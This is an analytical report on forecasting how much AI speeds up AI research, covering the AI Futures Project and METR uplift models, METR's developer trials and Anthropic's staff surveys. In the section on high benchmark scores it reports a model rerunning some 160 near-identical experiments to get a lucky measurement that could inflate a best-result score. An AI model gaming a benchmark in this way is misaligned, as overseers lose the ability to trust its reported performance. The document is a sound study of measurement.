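Even after a model is finished, its place on the trend is uncertain. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 162.0 with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0. That interval covers nearly nine months of progress at 15 points a year. Adding new benchmarks and models also changes old scores. Opus 5 had 162.1 points in Anthropic's July calculation and 160.7 in September's.

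### Anchoring the forecast on uplift

The AI Futures Project mainly wants to know when a lab will have an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group used to predict this from time horizons. But it isn't clear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and forecasters disagree strongly about how much the trend will curve upward. In August 2026, the group gave most weight to uplift instead. Uplift is harder to measure, but the group is much less uncertain about how much uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder.

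In its simplest form, the new method has three inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, gives these medians for them:

- AI makes software engineers at the leading labs 2x as productive at present.
- Excess uplift, which is 1.0 at that point, doubles every five months.
- The uplift of an Automated Coder is 20x.

With these medians, uplift reaches 3x after five months, 5x after ten and 20x after about 21. The full version of the group's model has a median of 32x for an Automated Coder, but using this figure would add less than four months, because excess uplift is growing quickly by then. The forecast depends much more on the doubling time than on which of these two figures is used.

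Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time comes partly from Anthropic's staff surveys. The median estimate of uplift was 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and seven months later the average was 4x for Mythos Preview. Excess uplift (the multiplier minus one) therefore rose from 0.25 to 3.0, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. But Mythos Preview was ahead of the earlier capability trend, so the AI Futures Project instead used the later date at which that trend would have produced an equally capable model. This lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to five, partly in deference to Greenblatt and to his colleague Eli Lifland, who both thought progress was slower.

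He concedes that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the bias has grown. That is true if staff exaggerate the excess over 1x by the same factor each time. But the bias may differ between the two surveys because they used different samples. The 1.25x came from 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, and the 4x came from an optional poll of the technical staff. The doubling time is sensitive to such differences. If the first figure was right and the true value for Mythos Preview was 1.55x, as Greenblatt guesses, the doubling time after the same correction is 11 months.

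If excess uplift doubles every five months while the ECI rises by 15 points a year, each doubling corresponds to 6.25 points. For example, if staff have an uplift of 2x and the successor is predicted to score 10 points higher, their excess uplift grows by a factor of 2^(10/6.25) = 3.0, from 1 to 3, for a total uplift of 4x. By the same rule, a model that beats the trend by 5.8 points, as Mythos Preview did, brings 1.9 times as much excess uplift as a model on the trend, if Anthropic's points are about the same size as Epoch's.

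The full model assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises, eventually reaching all of them. Under these assumptions, excess uplift grows roughly exponentially for now and speeds up as an Automated Coder gets close. The group also runs the model with time horizon or company revenue as the anchor, and all three versions give similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this somewhat reassuring, but the versions share assumptions about how fast capability will grow, and the group admits it may have leaned toward inputs that confirmed its existing views.

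### METR's simpler model

Kwa prefers uplift to time horizon for similar reasons. His timelines model for METR has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Project's had 33 as of February 2026. One of those 33 parameters controls whether growth in the time horizon accelerates, and Kwa notes that it could move the date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to settle that parameter's value, and that even rough estimates of uplift would narrow the forecast more.

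His model also shows why excess uplift might grow exponentially. He measures capability by effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and assumes that the automated share of research work, f, follows a logistic curve in its logarithm:

f / (1 − f) = (effective compute / E)^v

Here E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the work, and v sets how strongly automation increases with capability. Since Kwa's uplift is 1/(1 − f), his excess uplift is f/(1 − f), which is the left side of this equation. Excess uplift therefore doubles at regular intervals as long as effective compute grows at a steady rate.

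Kwa puts annual growth at 5x for algorithmic efficiency and 2.6x for compute, so effective compute grows 13x a year. He puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. These figures imply that excess uplift doubles every 4.9 to 13.6 months, with a midpoint of about nine months. Kwa also records David Rein's view that the range for 1/v should start at 2.1, which would make the fastest doubling time 6.8 months. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is near the fast end of Kwa's range and faster than Rein's range allows.

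Some of this gap may arise because Kokotajlo's figure covers only coding, where AI helps most, while Kwa's covers all research work. Kwa also made his guesses two months before Mythos Preview came out. The table uses Kokotajlo's 3.5 and 5 months and the middle of Kwa's range, and starts from either Kokotajlo's 2x or Greenblatt's 1.55x. The last column gives the incremental uplift of a successor that arrives after five months.

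| Uplift now | Doubling time of excess uplift | After five months | After ten months | Incremental uplift at five months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 3.7x | 8.2x | 1.85x |
| 2x | 5 months | 3.0x | 5.0x | 1.50x |
| 2x | 9 months | 2.5x | 3.2x | 1.23x |
| 1.55x | 3.5 months | 2.5x | 5.0x | 1.60x |
| 1.55x | 5 months | 2.1x | 3.2x | 1.35x |
| 1.55x | 9 months | 1.8x | 2.2x | 1.17x |

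The highest total is about twice the lowest after five months and nearly four times the lowest after ten. All six rows rest on the assumption that the successor is exactly on the capability trend, so the true uncertainty is larger.

We can't yet tell from past data which row is best. Kwa doubts that testing his model on data from before 2026 would be useful, because AI automated so little research before 2025. He suggests repeating uplift studies over the years, or giving older models the work people now give to newer ones to see how much of it the older models could have done.

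### High scores on well-defined tasks

A rule that converts capability into uplift assumes that benchmarks measure the abilities that research needs. Anthropic's training-code task is a good test of this assumption because it resembles real research. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x. In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

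Neither 52x nor the 17-fold improvement in a year is an uplift for staff. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A harder version of the task, which starts from code that someone has already optimized, makes the point clearly. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports these average speedups:

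| Model | Original task | Harder version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51x | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 70x | 8x |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69x | 14x |

A forecaster who looked only at the original task would expect Opus 5 to be about as useful as Mythos 5, but one who looked at the harder version would expect a big improvement. Anthropic's internal measures of research acceleration did not jump when Opus 5 arrived. Opus 4.7 also nearly matches Mythos Preview on the task, despite scoring almost five points lower on Anthropic's ECI.

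By April 2026, Anthropic's best model, Mythos Preview, had passed the human thresholds on nearly all of the company's automated research tasks. Yet Anthropic judged that the model wasn't close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and it stopped using the tasks as evidence that its models lacked dangerous research abilities. In one failure Anthropic describes, the model ran about 160 further experiments on an optimization job, mostly on identical code, trying to get a lucky measurement. This might have raised its score on a benchmark that keeps only the best result.

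### Open research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on research that has no score to improve. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data meets unfamiliar data. The agent got six days for each question, along with $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

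The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable text. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to the early ideas of Kirgis and colleagues, but dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours because of tests too small to be conclusive. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Automated reviewers found many of the flaws that the researchers later criticized, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues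 repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

Before the experiment, the team asked twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy for predictions. Even they underestimated the agents' engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about it expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But their median probability that a paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30%.

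The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The study also tested whether an agent can take over a whole project, which is much harder than speeding up a researcher. A researcher who chose the hypotheses and noticed when a test was too small could have saved a lot of time with the same agent. The result is therefore compatible with an uplift of 2x. It is harder to reconcile with extending the exponential to 10x or 20x, where AI would have to make most of the judgments that these agents got wrong. In terms of Amdahl's law, newer models have greatly sped up the engineering but have done less to increase the share of research that AI can handle.

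How much this matters depends on what share of a lab's research consists of open questions, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most progress comes from improving a known metric, agents can already do much of the work. In one experiment Anthropic describes, agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor and perfect supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They generated their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

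Models' research judgment may also be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice, and asked various models for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. But at 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so the models would have been poor replacements for the researcher in those cases.

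METR found the same uneven profile when it assessed Mythos 5.1. According to the findings Anthropic published, the model was markedly better than public models at speeding up NanoGPT training under a limited budget, but remained below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual arguments. METR suspects that feedback in much real AI research is sparser and more expensive than in most evaluations. It had the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably gives researchers more uplift than Mythos Preview, but didn't try to estimate how much more.

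## Controlled experiments on work with and without AI

Kokotajlo's 2x and Greenblatt's 1.55x estimates of present uplift are informed guesses, because neither could see what the same staff would have achieved without AI. A randomized controlled trial makes that comparison directly. The experimenters list tasks and randomly decide for each one whether the person doing it may use AI. Apart from AI access, the two groups of tasks differ only by chance, so if one group takes much longer, AI is the likely reason.

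Controlled experiments usually report the change in time, which isn't the same as the change in speed. If AI cuts the time for a task by 20%, people work 1/0.8 = 1.25x as fast. If it adds 20%, they work 0.83x as fast. Because the experimenters fix the tasks before random assignment, the result is closest to uplift on old tasks.

### METR's early-2025 trial

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. On average, the projects had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had five years' experience with their project and had made 1,500 changes to it. METR paid them $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each finished task because that might have led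 them to split up tasks or lower their standards.

Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, split into tasks of two hours or less where possible, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with AI allowed or without it. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. METR gave the developers subscriptions and a short training session, since only 44% had used Cursor before.

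The developers reported their own working time, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review. METR checked these reports against screen recordings. For the recorded tasks, AI increased working time by 25% based on the recordings and by 24% based on the developers' reports.

To estimate the effect over all 246 tasks, METR fitted the equation

log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(predicted time without AI) + error

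where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The proportional change in time is then e^β − 1. The predicted time allows for differences in difficulty, which turned out to matter. The 136 tasks with AI took 34% longer on average than the 110 without, but they were also slightly harder by the developers' own predictions. After this correction, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

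METR tried several other estimation methods and got similar results. But the interval barely excludes zero, and it widens somewhat when the calculation also treats the 16 developers as a random sample.

### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%. So they believed that they had worked 1.25x as fast when they had actually worked 0.84x as fast, an overestimate of about half. (Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger gains.)

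The same people predicted how long their tasks would take fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. They also ranked the tasks by how much AI would help in roughly the right order, though they overestimated the benefit on all of them. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest gains, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell.

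People can also underestimate how much AI speeds them up, so dividing every self-reported uplift by 1.5 would make some estimates less accurate. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares METR's trial with an earlier one in which freelancers used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to write a small, self-contained program. They finished 56% faster than the control group but estimated their gain at only about 35%. People may also change their answers once they know about such results. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in METR's (2026) survey of technical workers.

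### Why the work took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- Developers overestimated AI and therefore used it when they would have been faster without it.
- They knew their projects so well that there was little for AI to add. The slowdown was greater on tasks they considered themselves expert in.
- The projects were large and complex, and AI sometimes made unwanted changes in unrelated parts of the code.
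- AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work.
- AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for the sake of older software.

The subgroup comparisons behind this list involve few tasks, and METR warns against relying on any single comparison. For example, the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI, which suggested that practice might matter a lot. After METR published the result, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, reported having over 100 hours of experience. With both developers included, the group's estimated gain fell from about 25% to about zero.

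METR also found evidence against some simpler explanations, such as developers ignoring the rules or abandoning tasks selectively. It didn't rule out that some developers accepted working more slowly because it was more comfortable. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and one said that working with AI felt like less effort.

For a forecast, the reasons for the 19% matter more than the number itself. Newer models can be more reliable, and perhaps better at handling large projects, even if the people and their work stay the same. Familiarity with the code depends on the people and their tasks, so it could still limit how much better models speed up a lab's experts.

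### The follow-up and its missing data

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller or newer projects. They contributed more than 800 tasks. METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

For the returning developers, AI reduced the time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. These estimates correspond to speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x. Both intervals include zero effect.

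Comparing the returning developers' result with the first trial's gives a rough incremental uplift of 1.45x (1.19/0.82) for about half a year of better tools. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 1.05x to 2.0x. Part of this change may come from which developers chose to return, since the first estimate includes six who didn't.

METR considers its new data very weak evidence about the size of the gain, and thinks they probably understate it. A made-up example shows how this can happen even though every coin flip is fair. Two developers each have 100 tasks that would take an hour apiece without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of the first developer's tasks and 80 of the second's, and does nothing for the others. If they could use AI on everything, the two lists would take 80 and 60 hours instead of 100 each, a saving of 30%. Then three things go wrong:

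1. The second developer refuses to join, because taking part would mean doing half the work without AI. Only the first developer's tasks remain, and the saving there is 20%.
2. The first developer holds back 20 of the 40 tasks where AI helps, so as not to risk having to do them by hand. The remaining 80 tasks take 70 hours with AI, a saving of 12.5%.
3. The developer gives up on some of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. If those were the ones that had turned out unexpectedly hard, the average time in that group falls, and AI appears to save even less.

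Something similar to each of these happened in METR's trial. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, and the lower pay probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted withholding some tasks. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* describes how a participant in the first trial also kept back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown found in that trial may therefore have been too pessimistic as well.

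METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also mentions that agents make it harder to measure the time spent on each task. If a developer starts an agent and spends the next hour on something else, it isn't clear which task that hour belongs to. Some developers said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote.

### How large the bias could be

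*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes METR's published data and estimates that AI reduced the time developers took to complete tasks by 6% across the whole sample. The estimated reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. In a separate model that allows the effect to vary between developers, the largest estimated reduction for any one developer was 25%.

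The author then supposes that half of all tasks and half of all developers are missing, and that the missing ones resemble those with the largest gains in the sample. This raises the overall reduction to about 20%, or 1.25x. The author chose assumptions that favor a high figure and doesn't offer it as a best guess. Half of all tasks is a lot, since METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least one task. But the true figure could be above 1.25x, because the missing tasks may have much larger gains than any that developers submitted. One developer told METR that they avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI, which is 90% less time.

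The next table starts from the 6% reduction and adds missing work, measured by the hours it would have taken without AI.

| Share of work missing | Speed if AI halves the time on missing work | Speed if AI saves 90% of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.12x | 1.17x |
| One third | 1.26x | 1.52x |
| One half | 1.39x | 1.92x |

The trial is therefore compatible with almost no gain or with a gain of nearly 2x, depending on work that nobody measured. But the higher figures overstate the gain in value if they include tasks that nobody would have done without AI. METR's estimate is probably a lower bound on the time saved, but less clearly a lower bound on the value gained.

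### From open-source projects to a frontier lab

No frontier lab appears to have published a randomized trial of AI with its own research staff. The closest is a trial with ordinary software engineers at Google, the parent company of Google DeepMind. In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024) gave 96 engineers the same task of adding a logging service to existing code they hadn't seen before. Half could use three of Google's AI features, which completed code, adjusted pasted code and wrote code from plain-language instructions.

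In the experiment by Paradis and colleagues, all the engineers did the same task, so none could hold back tasks where AI would help most. Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for seniority and coding habits, the estimated reduction in time was about 21%, with an interval from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase. Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating their own team's tools could have biased the results.

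| Trial | Participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, summer 2024 | 96 | −21% | −40% to +3% | 1.27x |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

The Google engineers had older AI than METR's first group but gained more from it, which fits METR's finding that familiarity with the code makes AI less useful. Researchers at a frontier lab often write short programs for new experiments, where a gain like Google's is more plausible. The engineers who maintain the lab's software for large training runs are more like METR's developers, because they know a large and complicated system well.

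Lab staff also have internal models that nobody outside can use, and far larger budgets for running them. METR's first group usually sampled no more than a few thousand tokens, or pieces of words, from a model at a time. Becker and colleagues suggest that a model could be more reliable if it made many attempts and selected the best, and a lab can easily afford those attempts. Its staff can also keep several agents working at once. The internal models and larger budgets should both make their uplift on coding higher than in the trials, where every model is well behind those the labs now have.

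Research involves more than coding, so speedups measured on coding can overstate the speedup of research. METR's first trial left out even some of the developers' ordinary work, such as design discussions and reviewing other people's code. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI cuts that time by 18%, as it did for METR's returning developers, Amdahl's law gives an uplift of only 1.10x on the whole week's tasks. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering but made poor research decisions, so there is little reason to assume that AI speeds up the other half as much as coding.

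Short trials can also miss problems that come from finishing code quickly. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people with coding agents did better on an initial programming task but understood the resulting code less well. They were no more accurate when extending it, though they preferred working with the agents. A researcher who doesn't understand the code may misread the experiment it runs. None of the trials in the table followed people long enough to measure these later problems.

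### Randomizing early access to a new model

The ideal experiment for a speedup forecast would run inside the lab, after a new model is ready but before all staff have it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI assistance. One of them called phased rollouts an underused opportunity, because companies often can't give a new technology to everyone at once. If they chose the order at random, they would have an experiment at little extra cost. The registry entry for *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* describes a large technology firm that randomized access to AI tools, though among sales and support staff rather than researchers.

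At a frontier lab, the experiment might go like this:

1. The lab fixes one version of the new model for the whole study and matches its research teams into pairs that do similar work.
2. Every team lists the tasks it plans to do and predicts how long they will take with its present tools.
3. A coin flip decides which team in each pair gets the model at once and which gets it six weeks later. Until then, the waiting team keeps the old model.
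4. Teams record their hours on the listed tasks. Senior researchers who don't know which team had the new model also judge how valuable each team's total output was.
5. The lab compares the two groups over the six weeks, then checks whether the gap closes once the waiting teams have access.

If one group uses the old model and the other uses the new one, nobody has to work without AI, which should reduce the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. The comparison also measures the incremental uplift without a separate estimate of the old model's uplift. Randomizing whole teams is important because colleagues share code and advice.

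Randomizing teams makes small effects harder to detect. Suppose a lab has 40 teams of five, its tasks are as variable as those in METR's first trial, and 5% of the remaining variation in time is between teams. To have an 80% chance of detecting an incremental uplift of 1.2x, the lab needs about 630 tasks, or 16 per team, which is a modest number for six weeks. For an uplift of 1.1x, no number of tasks would give the lab that chance unless it also compared each team with its own earlier record.

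The main drawback is the delay. If 100 people wait six weeks for the new model, they do 600 person-weeks of work with the older one. If the new model would have made them 1.2x as productive, the lab loses the equivalent of 120 person-weeks. A lab that would have phased the release anyway loses much less.

Several biases would remain. Waiting teams may benefit from code that other teams wrote with the new model, which would make the uplift look too small. They may also borrow a colleague's access, though a lab can check its logs for this, and some experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest letting people admit it afterwards without penalty. A waiting team might save up the tasks that suit the new model best, which would make its first weeks with access look unusually productive. Staff will know which model they have, so enthusiasm could affect how hard they work. If the faster teams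 use more of a shared pool of computing power, the waiting teams' experiments slow down, which exaggerates the gain for the lab as a whole. Six weeks is also a short time to learn what a new model can do.

This design can't measure total uplift, because everyone in it uses AI. To measure that, the lab could add a small set of fixed tasks and have staff do some of them without AI during paid hours. METR is considering both fixed tasks and shorter, more intensive trials for its future work. Randomizing by developer instead of by task would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but METR expects that even more of them would refuse to take part.

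The fixed tasks should include research as well as code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a workable format in which five evaluators each tried to reproduce results from ten published papers, five with an agent's help and five without. At a lab, staff could reproduce internal results they hadn't worked on, or find a planted error in an experiment. Multiplying the old model's total uplift by the new model's incremental uplift would give the new model's total uplift, if both figures cover the same mix of work.

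## Surveys of lab staff and other technical workers

Until a lab runs such an experiment, most of the public evidence on uplift inside frontier labs comes from staff surveys. Anthropic has surveyed its staff repeatedly since August 2025, with results from 1.25x to 4x. Surveys are cheap, they can cover research as well as coding, and a lab can ask about a model that nobody outside the lab has used. But respondents have to imagine doing the same work without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect even on tasks they had just finished.

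### Anthropic's surveys from August 2025 to April 2026

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, whose best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. On average, they said that AI was helping them get 50% more done, and that it had helped them get 20% more done a year earlier. They also reported that the share of their work involving Claude had risen from 28% to 59% over that year.

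Both averages are rough. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* has answers in bands 20 percentage points wide, with a single answer for every gain above 100%. About 14% of respondents chose that top answer, so the average depends on the number Anthropic assigned to it. If Anthropic counted it as 110% but these people really gained 220%, the overall average should have been 65%. Staff also answered the question about the previous year from memory, and anyone who had joined since then had to remember another job.

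Anthropic's staff reported that nobody would otherwise have done 27% of their work with Claude, or about 16% of all their work. For someone whose output rose from 100 units to 150, that extra work would be about 24 units, roughly half of the gain. If that extra work is worth half as much as the rest, the uplift in value is 1.38x.

The next surveys were much smaller. In November 2025, Anthropic asked 18 technical staff about Claude Opus 4.5, most of them from among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. They spent over two hours testing the model on their own research tasks before estimating their gain. The median was 100% and the mean 220%. (Anthropic wanted a median below 3x before it would rule out that the model had crossed the next threshold in its safety policy.)

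In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6 and deliberately included staff from general research channels and infrastructure. Their estimated gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. The figure of about 4x for Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later. The table converts all the gains into uplift and includes the survey on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Kokotajlo used for his doubling time.

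| Date | Best model covered | Respondents | Reported uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 132 engineers and researchers | Mean 1.5x |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 researchers, 6 of whom gave an estimate | Median 1.25x |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users | Median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 from a wider range of roles | Median 2x, mean 2.52x |
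| February–April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 volunteers | Geometric mean about 4x |

### The poll behind the 4x figure

Anthropic revealed little about the survey when it first published the 4x figure. It said that it had asked technical staff about their uplift compared with no AI at all, that the answers varied widely, and that their geometric mean was about 4x. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so the geometric mean of 2x and 8x is 4x. It suits multipliers because a few huge answers affect it less than they affect an ordinary mean.) Anthropic also said that it took the result seriously and that the result matched its own experience of the model.

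The method appeared nine days later in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), a Chinese translation of that card, the figure came from an informal Slack poll. Staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24, so the poll must have taken place in the six weeks before the model's announcement. Anthropic asked staff how much AI had sped up their output over the past week, compared with having no access to models. The options were 1x, 1.25x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 5x, 10x, and 20x or above. Anthropic told staff a quick estimate was fine and asked them to skip the question if they hadn't used the model in a meaningful way.

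The question's wording mixes two kinds of uplift. It is about everything people produced in the past week, which is close to uplift on new tasks. But in the example below it, 1.25x means 25% more output on core projects that the team would do with or without AI, which is closer to uplift on old tasks. Someone who read only the question could give a much higher number than someone who also read the example. If coding took half of the week before AI and is now seven times as fast, uplift is 4x on new tasks and 1.75x on old tasks.

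The answer options may also have affected the results. The August 2025 questionnaire and the Slack poll each had eight options, but only one in August was for an uplift above 2x, while four in the Slack poll were for 3x or more. People who aren't sure tend to pick an option near the middle, which was a gain of 20% to 60% in August and 2x or 3x in the Slack poll. Nobody has tested how much this affected Anthropic's results, but the difference in options alone would push the answers in the direction they moved.

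The 130 respondents chose to take part, and people who get a lot out of a new model are probably more likely to answer a poll about it. If a third of the technical staff answered, with a geometric mean of 4x, and the others would have had a geometric mean of 1.5x, the geometric mean for everyone would be 2.1x. Anthropic hasn't said how many people saw the poll, so the share who answered could be quite different from a third.

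Anthropic has serious doubts about the number because it doesn't expect people's quick reactions to such a question to produce reliable data, especially since someone with a weaker model would often have been doing a different kind of work. It thinks the poll has some use for tracking changes over time, which would be enough to forecast incremental uplift, but only if the poll stays the same from one model to the next.

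### Dividing one survey by another

A simple estimate of what Mythos Preview added divides its 4x by the 2.52x for Opus 4.6. This gives 1.59, so staff appear to be 59% more productive with the new model than with the old one.

But 4x is a geometric mean and 2.52x an ordinary one, which high answers pull up. The highest of the 16 answers for Opus 4.6 was a gain of 700%, or 8x, and it makes up a fifth of the total. Without that one person, the mean is 2.15x and the apparent improvement is 86%. Anthropic didn't publish the geometric mean for Opus 4.6. One invented set of answers that matches the published range, median and mean has a geometric mean of 2.23x. (It consists of 1.3, three answers of 1.5, two of 1.75, four of 2, two of 2.5, two of 3, one of 4 and one of 8.)

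| Average used for Opus 4.6 | Uplift | Apparent gain from Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of all 16 answers | 2.52x | 59% |
| Geometric mean of the invented answers | 2.23x | 79% |
| Mean without the highest answer | 2.15x | 86% |
| Median | 2x | 100% |

The geometric mean is the fairest comparison but still imprecise with only 16 people. If both groups were random samples of the staff, and about two thirds of the Slack poll answers were between 1.8x and 9x, the 95% interval for the ratio would be about 1.4x to 2.3x.

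Neither group was a random sample, and a change of respondents can affect the results more than a change of model. The mean uplift fell from 3.2x for Opus 4.5 to 2.52x for Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that its earlier surveys focused on "superusers", which explains the fall much better than the newer model making staff a fifth less productive. The unchanged median of 2x doesn't prove that the newer model added nothing, because surveying a less enthusiastic group may have hidden a real gain. The drop from 1.5x in August 2025 to 1.25x for Sonnet 4.5 is just as hard to attribute to the models.

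Anthropic changed the survey's respondents, question and type of average between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The surveys are therefore compatible with an incremental uplift well below or well above 1.59x.

Anthropic wrote in the instructions for its Slack poll that it wanted to compare an early version of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, both relative to having no tools, but the Opus 4.7 system card gives no result for Opus 4.6. If the same people rated both models on the same scale, the ratio of the two averages would be the best estimate any lab has of incremental uplift (the speedup from the new model relative to the previous one), because exaggeration by a constant factor would cancel out.

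Asking people to compare models directly can be informative even in a small group. In the February survey, nobody rated the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 as larger than the step from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. This is better evidence of the relative size of the two steps than the difference between any of the averages.

### Greenblatt's objection

In his post at Redwood Research, Greenblatt accepted that staff had reported 4x but objected that outsiders couldn't tell what the figure meant or how much Anthropic believed it. It was nearly the only direct public evidence of acceleration from a model that outsiders couldn't test, and the situation would be radical if the figure were literally true. He asked for the exact question and how long people had spent on it. He also asked for the views of Anthropic and of individual leaders, such as co-founder Jared Kaplan, on serial labor acceleration.

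His own guess, which he describes as low-confidence and low-precision, is a serial labor acceleration of about 1.55x for the company's staff and 1.75x for research engineering alone. He also thinks well-informed Anthropic employees who have considered the question in some detail would put the acceleration closer to 1.5x than to 4x. This is his impression, and he gives no count.

The 4x and 1.55x figures are far apart, but they may describe the same staff. Suppose the 4x means that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, and that staff used to spend half their time coding. Coding must then be seven times as fast, since (7 + 1) / 2 = 4. Under the square-root rule for value, the serial labor acceleration is √7 = 2.65x. If staff also overstate their speed by 50%, as the developers in METR's first trial did, their real speedup on current work is 2.67x and the serial labor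 acceleration is 2.1x.

For exaggeration alone to explain a true figure of 1.55x, staff would have to overstate their speedup by a factor of about 2.4. A smaller overstatement would be enough if the volunteers in the poll gained more than their colleagues, or if much of the extra code was worth less than the square-root rule assumes. All of this is plausible, but reaching 1.55x this way takes several corrections in the same direction. The poll fits a serial figure of around 2x somewhat better than 1.55x, though it is weak evidence for either.

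Greenblatt would change his mind a lot given better evidence about the current level of uplift, and he expects that some people at Anthropic would too. This makes current uplift unusually useful to measure, because people who disagree about when AI will automate research also disagree about how large the uplift is today, and a lab could check it now.

### Answers that change after a conversation

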